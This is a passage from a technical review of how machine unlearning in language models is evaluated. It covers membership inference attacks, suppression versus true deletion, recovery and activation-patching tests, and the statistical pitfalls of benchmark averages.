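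PrivLeak divides by the reference's AUC, which also enlarges the figures for rare emails. After gradient ascent, the AUC was 0.040 above the reference for both the random emails and the real rare ones. The rare emails get a higher PrivLeak, 0.127 instead of 0.089, only because their reference AUC is lower, at 0.315. For the altered emails, the AUC was somewhat further above the reference, by 0.058.

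Results for GPT-2 were mixed on two other sets of texts. In one, the researchers treated court records from rarely mentioned years as the rare examples. Gradient ascent removed 66 percent of the leakage from random records, 89 percent from records whose year had been changed to a rare one, and 60 percent from real records from rare years.

The best evidence of resistance to unlearning comes from the other set, which used email domains instead of area codes. Gradient ascent pushed the random emails well past the reference, but it removed only about 35 percent of the leakage from real emails with rare domains. The rare domain probably isn't the cause, because random emails that differed only in having a rare domain moved as far as the originals. Something else about the real emails, such as their content or style, may have made them harder to unlearn.

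Wei and colleagues recommend Langevin unlearning, which adds random noise during both the original training and the unlearning. Its PrivLeak for GPT-2 was low, at 0.093 for random emails and 0.157 for real emails with rare area codes. But the noisy training alone had already reduced these figures to 0.097 and 0.170. Most of the benefit came from preventing memorization, so Langevin unlearning can do little for a model originally trained without this noise.

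### Negative leakage and a shared area code

On Llama-2, gradient ascent produced values of −0.562 for random emails, −0.430 for altered ones and −0.464 for real rare ones. Wei and colleagues count large negative values like these as leakage, since an attacker could recognize an email from its unnaturally high loss. By that standard, the random emails leaked the most.

These numbers mainly reflect a broken model. Its perplexity on test emails rose from about 9.5 to several billion, while a model that gave every token in Llama-2's vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of about 32,000. The model can no longer predict ordinary text, so small differences between groups of emails mean little.

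Gradient difference left Llama-2 almost intact, so it gives a fairer comparison. The attack's AUC fell most for the altered emails, by 0.208, compared with 0.100 for the real rare ones and 0.078 for the random ones. SCRUB also affected the altered emails most, lowering the AUC from 0.606 to 0.567, and had almost no effect on the other two groups.

This may be because Wei and colleagues gave all the altered emails the same area code, 484. In the GPT-2 experiment, they altered 100 of the 10,000 training emails, so 484 became fairly common in the training data. The model could learn from any of them that 484 sometimes begins a phone number, and unlearning one email could make that code less likely in all the others. The original model leaks more about a group like this because the reference model it is compared with has hardly seen the code, but an unlearning method can remove the shared code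 for the whole group at once.

The altered emails are therefore more like one unusual fact repeated in 100 documents than 100 separate rare facts. A better test would give each email a different rare code and compare the altered emails with unseen emails altered in the same way, so that the two groups differed only in whether the model had trained on them.

### Exposure that moves to other examples

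Removing the most exposed training examples protects the rest less than one might expect. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) used LiRA, a membership inference attack, to find the 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images that were easiest to identify, most of them odd or mislabeled. When set to mistake only one in 10,000 unseen images for training data, LiRA identified 1.5 percent of all training images but only 0.1 percent of those outside the exposed group.

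When the researchers removed the exposed group and trained new models, the attack should have caught about 0.1 percent of the remaining images, but it caught 0.6 percent. Some images that had seemed safe were now exposed. Removing 5,000 random images had no such effect, so the smaller training set doesn't explain the increase.

The effect is local. Carlini and colleagues studied ten images that became much more exposed, on which the attack's average accuracy rose from 71 to 90 percent. Removing only 25 carefully chosen images for each one raised accuracy to 82 percent. The model had learned much of the same information from those 25 images, which made the remaining image harder for the attack to identify. Duplicates have the strongest effect of this kind. For the five images whose exposure depended most on duplicates, removing one or two copies raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage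 points.

The two scans of the sewing-machine manual would mask each other in the same way. A developer who tested each scan might conclude that neither needs unlearning. But if someone then had one removed, the other would become easy to identify.

Carlini and colleagues conclude that a membership test is a poor audit of unlearning, because its result holds only for the exact training set. A developer who handles deletion requests one at a time would have to retest the earlier ones after each new request. An attacker could exploit the effect by requesting the deletion of images that mask someone else's.

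*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) reports that retained data can become more exposed even when the developer deletes other data perfectly, by retraining without it. On CIFAR-10, an attack correctly identified 80.27 percent of the retained images as training data before retraining and 90.87 percent afterward. These figures don't include how many unseen images the attack misidentified as training data, so part of the rise could come from the attack labeling more images as training data overall.

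### Weak signals in large pretrained models

Most of these experiments used models trained on the same data many times. Large language models often process a document only once in pretraining, and attackers rarely have the resources to train comparison models of that size. Attacks that need less compute often do little better than guessing. Some earlier studies reported higher scores, but their unseen texts were newer than the training texts, so the attacks may have detected differences in date rather than membership in the training data.

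In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tested whether a stronger attack would do better. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text and applied LiRA with 128 comparison models. After one pass over a training set of the recommended size, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and the largest model's was 0.553. Repetition helped the attack. Training a model with 44 million parameters twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

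If the strongest attack scores 0.55 before unlearning, a score of 0.50 afterward is very weak evidence of forgetting, because the attack was already close to chance. The attack may also still identify a few documents even when its average score is low, so researchers also need to check how many examples it identifies at a very low false positive rate.

Hayes and colleagues also found that texts that appeared later in training tended to be more vulnerable to membership inference. This fits the Hubble experiments, in which models forgot text that had appeared only early in training. Using membership inference to test the effect of rarity therefore also requires comparing documents from the same stage of training.

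A membership inference attack's success on a text did not correlate with whether the model could be made to reproduce that text, so a developer who worries about extraction has to test for it separately. One possible reason is that a widely copied passage can be easy to extract even though no single copy is detectable.

### Checking the test against a retrained model

A membership inference AUC near 0.5 is a common sign of successful unlearning, but it can be misleading even when the attack works well. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) fine-tuned two small language models on book excerpts or scientific papers, then retrained them without the forget set as a reference for perfect deletion. By this standard, the retrained models should have scored about 0.5, but they scored between 0.122 and 0.474 across the four combinations of model and text.

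The lowest scores came from a benchmark that labels books by whether they were probably in a model's pretraining data. The forget set contained books that probably were, and the comparison set contained books that probably weren't, so the two sets differed even for a model that had never been fine-tuned on either. In one case, Gulati and Wunder replaced the comparison set with unused books from the same source as the forget set, and the reference's score rose from 0.257 to 0.523.

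The emails have a similar problem, because the retrained GPT-2's AUCs all fall below the 0.45 to 0.55 range that Gulati and Wunder accept. They were 0.448 for random emails, 0.414 for altered ones and 0.315 for real rare ones. PrivLeak partly corrects for this by subtracting the reference's AUC, but the same change in AUC may mean different things for groups with different baselines.

Gulati and Wunder also require that unlearning raise the loss on the forget set by at least half as much as retraining would, hardly change the loss on the retain set, and raise perplexity by no more than 10 percent. None of the versions of gradient difference, NPO or SCRUB that they tested met all the requirements. Some badly damaged models still passed the membership test, since a model that predicts everything poorly may predict the forget set no better than unseen text.

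An attack with a good AUC may still be a poor way to find deleted records when few records have been deleted. Suppose there is one deleted record for every 100 others, and an attack flags 80 percent of the deleted records and 10 percent of the others. Only about 7 percent of the records it flags will have been deleted.

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, argue that the usual attacks are poorly suited to testing unlearning. These attacks learn to separate training examples from unseen ones, but unlearning can make an example resemble neither. An attack's failure to recognize the example as training data therefore doesn't show that the model has forgotten it. The method they propose instead estimates how far the internal representations of the forget set have moved from those of training examples toward those of unseen ones, without training any comparison models. But it treats the forget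 set as a mixture of the two, which is hard to reconcile with their argument that unlearned examples can resemble neither. The per-example attack of Hayes and colleagues largely avoids this problem because its comparison models have also gone through unlearning.

Some direct evidence from language models suggests a third state for unlearned text, distinct from both retained and unseen text. In *REMIND*, Cohen, Nemcovesky and Mendelson (2025) replaced some of the words in a text with similar ones and measured how the loss changed. The loss varied less around unlearned text than around retained or unseen text, even when the groups' losses on the original wording overlapped. This pattern can reveal that unlearning was applied to a text, but not whether the model still contains the information.

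For now, membership inference is better at exposing failures than at confirming success. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) uses it to set a lower bound on $\varepsilon$, the allowed distance between the unlearned model and the retrained reference in the formal definition of unlearning. Methods with a mathematical guarantee had very low bounds. Methods without one, including those commonly used for language models, regularly had bounds in the tens or higher. With $\delta = 0$, an $\varepsilon$ of 10 means some outcomes could be about 22,000 times as likely after unlearning as after retraining, or vice versa. A low bound, however, could mean only that the attack was weak.

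The Hubble models allow a fairer test on rare text, because the texts their developers held back at random are comparable to the inserted ones. Researchers would first have to check that an attack can detect texts that appeared only once.

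## How to read the same test result for a rare fact and a common one

Suppose a developer has to delete 51 documents from a model's training data. One is the sewing-machine manual, the only document that gives the torque of 1.7 newton-meters. The other 50 are among 10,000 documents that name Paris as the capital of France. Both facts stand in for hazardous ones, so the developer also needs to know whether the model can still supply them.

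The table shows how three models should behave if the original model learned the torque. The retrained reference never trained on the 51 documents. The suppressing model still has both facts in its weights, but the developer has trained it to withhold the answers. In the recovery test, the developer trains each model on unrelated facts and then repeats the questions.

| Test | Fact | Original model | Retrained reference | Suppressing model |
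|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Torque | Correct | Wrong, except for lucky guesses | No answer |
| Direct question | Capital | Correct | Correct | No answer |
| Membership inference on the deleted documents | Torque | Detectable, if the model memorized the manual | Not detectable | Often still detectable |
| Membership inference on the deleted documents | Capital | Detectable only from each document's own wording | Not detectable | Often still detectable from the wording |
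| Recovery test | Torque | Correct | Still wrong | Correct answer returns |
| Recovery test | Capital | Correct | Correct | Correct answer returns |

### Which entries researchers have measured

Researchers don't appear to have run all three tests on a rare and a common fact in the same language model, so part of the table is based on reasoning rather than experiments.

The answers of the original model are well supported, because Kandpal and colleagues measured recall across a wide range of frequencies. They also retrained a model without any of the documents that matched certain questions, but the reference here loses only 50 of 10,000. Their results allow a rough estimate of what that would do. BLOOM's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points between 10 and 10,000 documents, or 10 points for each tenfold increase. If the same trend holds when documents disappear, the loss is

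$$10 \times \log_{10}\frac{10{,}000}{9{,}950} \approx 0.02 \text{ points},$$

which is far too small to measure.

The closest experiment to the two-fact case is *DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with a known number of sources for each fact. It describes 120 invented professors in five documents, each written in a different style. All five documents cover the same 60 professors, and each also covers 12 who appear nowhere else. After unlearning one document, a model should still answer questions about the 60 but not about that document's 12. Most of the nine unlearning methods tested could remove the document's wording, but they often failed to remove its unique facts without damaging the shared ones. *DUSK* tests both kinds of fact with direct questions, but a "common" fact here has only five source documents, and deleting one removes a fifth of them instead of 0.5 percent.

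For the suppressing model, the best evidence on membership comes from *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026). The researchers unlearned facts about the invented authors in TOFU, which, like the torque, a model can learn only from the forget set. Their membership score is 1 when an attack does equally well against the unlearned model and the reference, and 0 when the two results are as far apart as the scale allows. Every version of ordinary refusal training scored about 0. But a variant teaches the model to prefer "I don't know" to the correct answer, and its best overall version scored 0.76.

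Deeb and Roger's experiments with birthdays support the recovery entries for the torque, though their models learned the birthdays in fine-tuning. The membership and recovery entries for the capital are based only on reasoning.

### Reading the results for the capital

The reference model passes the membership test and still names Paris. If the capital were hazardous, passing that test wouldn't show that the danger was gone. A model that stops naming Paris differs from the reference, so the missing answer isn't evidence that the developer deleted the 50 documents correctly.

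*Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) calls this limit the "deletion floor", meaning the error that exact retraining leaves on the deleted examples. This error can be low when the remaining data is redundant, and it is close to zero for the capital.

A similar limit applies to word-for-word recall. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), researchers removed matching text from the training data and looked for passages that models could still complete. One was a list of US presidents with their terms of office. The model could continue it from John Adams to Thomas Jefferson and beyond, presumably because many other texts contain the same names and dates.

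The membership test can also go wrong for common facts. Jeung and colleagues note that deleted and unseen documents should not look identical even after ideal unlearning, because the deleted ones contain facts that the model also learned elsewhere. The reference easily predicts "Paris" in the 50 deleted articles, so an attack might mistake them for training data if the unseen articles are about places whose capitals it predicts less easily. The unseen articles should therefore also name Paris as the capital. Readers also have to check what the sign of the result means, because Jeung and colleagues interpret a negative leakage score as too little forgetting, whereas in Wei and colleagues' study of emails it meant too much.

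The proof by Radić and colleagues implies that a developer can't tell which kind of fact they have from the model and the forget set alone. Two identical models might both name Paris, yet only one should keep doing so. The developer has to search the retain set for other documents that state the fact.

### Reading the results for the torque

Removing the manual should make the model unable to give the torque and make the manual undetectable. Each test's result can therefore be used to check the other's, which isn't possible in the same way for the capital.

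If the model stops giving the torque but an attack can still detect the manual, the developer needs to know whether the manual's text is more or less likely under the unlearned model than under the reference. Text that is still more likely suggests suppression, while less likely text suggests overforgetting, in which case the attack is detecting the unlearning procedure.

This reasoning works only if the model could give the torque in the first place, because a document can be detectable even when nobody can extract its contents. In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025), another version of their study of small language models, Hayes and colleagues examined the 1,000 texts their attack most confidently identified as training data. The model had 140 million parameters and had seen its training texts once. Of these 1,000 texts, 713 were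 training data, but the researchers couldn't extract any of them with meaningful probability. Even the easiest to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success.

The opposite disagreement, where the attack doesn't detect the manual but the model still answers 1.7, is more worrying. The developer may have missed a second scan or a forum post that quotes the figure. The model might also be inferring the torque from related documents, or the attack might be too weak to detect a manual that still influences the model. Searching for copies first is sensible because it could settle the matter without further training.

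### When a pass on the torque is misleading

When both signals are absent, the developer may have deleted the fact, but there are other explanations to rule out.

The model may never have known the torque, so every test needs a score from before unlearning. This score also helps the developer decide what to unlearn. *Confess What You Know* (2026) examines forget requests that include data the model never saw. During gradient ascent, the unseen data contributed little to forgetting and caused most of the harm to retained knowledge. The weight changes for memorized facts overlapped little with those that affect the retain set, but the changes were broader for facts the model had never memorized because the procedure had no specific target.

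A drop in score after unlearning should be compared with how much scores vary between training runs. Gulati and Wunder measure this variation by fine-tuning a second model on the same data, including the forget set, with different random choices. If the probability of "1.7" differs by as much between those two models as it dropped during unlearning, the drop isn't good evidence of forgetting.

The question's wording may also fail to draw out a fact the model has stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model usually produced it after reading the original passage up to the answer, and as known only if the model usually answered four questions correctly, two of them reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts but couldn't recall 25 to 33 percent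 without reasoning first. Popular and obscure facts differed by only a few percentage points in storage, but often by more than 25 points in recall.

An ordinary question is therefore especially likely to miss an obscure fact. The developer should also give the model the manual's text up to the number, and try several wordings, with and without reasoning. If the reference also gives the right number, a model can infer the answer from the passage or by reasoning. These Wikipedia facts are much better documented than the torque, so the percentages may not apply to facts from a single document.

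Finally, the model may be suppressing the answer. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, explain how an answer can vanish from the output while remaining inside the model. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of internal values by a matrix $W$ to get a score for every possible token. Let $v$ be a direction in which the internal values can move. If moving along $v$ raises every token's score by the same amount, the output probabilities don't change. Let $\varepsilon$ measure how far $W$ is from treating all tokens equally in this way. For information stored along $v$, they prove, under simplifying assumptions, that

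$$I(S; Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S),$$

where $S$ is the sensitive information, $Z$ the next token, $C$ the preceding text and $\mu_S$ the average position along $v$ for a given value of $S$. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, the output reveals nothing about $S$, but the internal values can still contain any amount of information about it.

They then trained small decoders on one part of the forget set to read answers from the models' internal layers, and tested them on another part. When asked for the year of Elton John's stag party, the model answered 2004 after NPO, but a decoder attached to an earlier layer produced the correct year, 2005. The decoders recovered substantial information across three benchmarks, which is stronger evidence than one correct year that could be luck.

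Lee and colleagues use a different method, activation patching, which needs no extra decoder. To test the torque, the developer would run the original model on the sentence leading up to "1.7" and replace its internal values at one layer with those of the reference. If the log-probability of "1.7" drops by 1.3, that layer carried information from the manual. If the same replacement with values from the unlearned model lowers it by only 0.3, unlearning has erased about 23 percent of the information at that layer. The overall score averages these percentages, giving more weight to layers with more information to lose.

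After ordinary refusal training, overall scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.25, where 1 means the information is as absent as in the reference. In one of these models, yes-or-no questions scored 0.62, while every other kind of question, including those about names and book titles, scored below 0.05. The best overall version of the preference-based variant scored 0.69.

This method works for the torque but not for the capital, because the reference's internal values also lead to "Paris". Inserting them would hardly lower the probability of the answer, which would leave the score undefined, so Lee and colleagues exclude such facts. The decoder has a similar limitation because it could probably read "Paris" from the reference too. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) therefore recommends comparing an unlearned model's internal values with those of a retrained reference, rather than only looking for traces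 of the answer.

### How an average hides twenty retained facts

The biology part of WMDP has 1,273 questions with four options each. Suppose that after unlearning a model still knows the answers to 20 questions about rare details and guesses on the other 1,253. Its expected score is

$$\frac{20 + 0.25 \times 1{,}253}{1{,}273} \approx 26.2\%,$$

about 1.2 percentage points above the 25 percent expected from guessing on everything. For a model that only guesses, the standard error of the score is

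$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{1{,}273}} \approx 1.2\%,$$

so luck alone could easily produce a difference of this size. A statistical test that wrongly flags 5 percent of guessing models would flag this one only about a quarter of the time. The model would have to retain about 51 answers before the test caught it 80 percent of the time.

Scoring the 20 questions separately makes the problem obvious. A model that guesses gets about 5 of them right, with a 4 percent chance of getting 9 or more and about a one in a trillion chance of getting all 20. But the developer has to choose the group before seeing the results, because anyone who searches through enough groups will find some that score well by luck.

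*Learning with Unlearning* (2026) notes that averages hide the same problem in membership tests. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that researchers have tested nearly all unlearning methods on random samples, without considering how strongly the model memorized each example. A random sample may contain very few rare facts.

Writing more versions of the same question is a poor way to enlarge the sample. If the results for any two versions have a correlation of $\rho$, then $m$ versions provide as much information about the overall share of retained facts as

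$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent questions. With a correlation of 0.8, ten versions are worth only about 1.2 independent questions, and no number of versions could be worth more than 1.25. Ten versions each of 20 questions would therefore give 200 results but only about as much information as 24 unrelated facts.

Rephrasing a question is still useful for finding out whether a particular fact survives in any form, as in Peleg and colleagues' experiment on the *Challenger* disaster. But if each version is multiple choice with four options, a model that guesses independently each time has a 94 percent chance of getting at least one of ten versions right. Open-ended questions are better because a model is much less likely to guess an answer like 1.7 newton-meters.

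### Whether measures of forgetting agree

Measures of the same kind can agree closely. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* used keyword searches, comparisons of meaning and another language model's judgments to score how much forgotten content returned in models' answers. The correlations between the three measures were all above 0.99.

Different kinds of measures often disagree. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight unlearning methods on the TOFU authors. Its forgetting score combines four measures of how well a model can still produce or recognize the answers, and a higher score means less remaining knowledge. Its membership score is highest when the model resembles the reference model.

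| Model | Forgetting score | Membership score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Retrained reference | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 |

The reference model scores only 0.31 for forgetting even though it was never trained on the facts, perhaps because it can predict parts of the answers from their form. Gradient difference therefore made its model forget far too much, as both its high forgetting score and its very low membership score show. Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings without using the membership score, which probably encouraged overforgetting. For facts with a single source, the best forgetting score is the one closest to the reference model's, not the highest.

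Lee and colleagues found that membership and activation patching disagreed in both directions. One model unlearned with NPO scored 0.88 on membership but 0.62 on erasure, while one unlearned with UNDIAL scored 0.09 on membership and 0.87 on erasure. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) tested whether eight measures of how unlearning breaks up a model's internal values tracked the success of four attacks, using 26 or 27 unlearned models. The measures reliably tracked the success of attacks that put examples in the prompt, but not that of membership inference.

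Researchers also get different results when they rank the measures. They check whether each measure separates models that saw the facts from models that didn't, and whether it stays reliable when someone compresses or retrains the model. ROUGE-L came second of 13 measures in *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which tested a model that handles images and text. ROUGE came fourth from last of 20 in Lee and colleagues' comparison, but they had changed the scoring to penalize falls in a measure as well as rises, so the two rankings aren't strictly comparable. Min-K%++, a membership measure, came last in both *Open-MMUnlearning* and Dorna and colleagues' study of 12 measures.

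These comparisons mostly use one score per model, which can't show whether two measures identify the same surviving facts. Lee and colleagues give one example of two measures disagreeing about a single fact, that an invented author writes historical fiction, after unlearning with the preference-based variant of refusal training. A measure that reads the answer directly from each layer gave an erasure score of 0.80, but activation patching gave 0.21. Lee and colleagues say the scores differ because unlearning changed how the model represents the answer, so that a fixed decoder could no longer read it but the original model's later layers still could.
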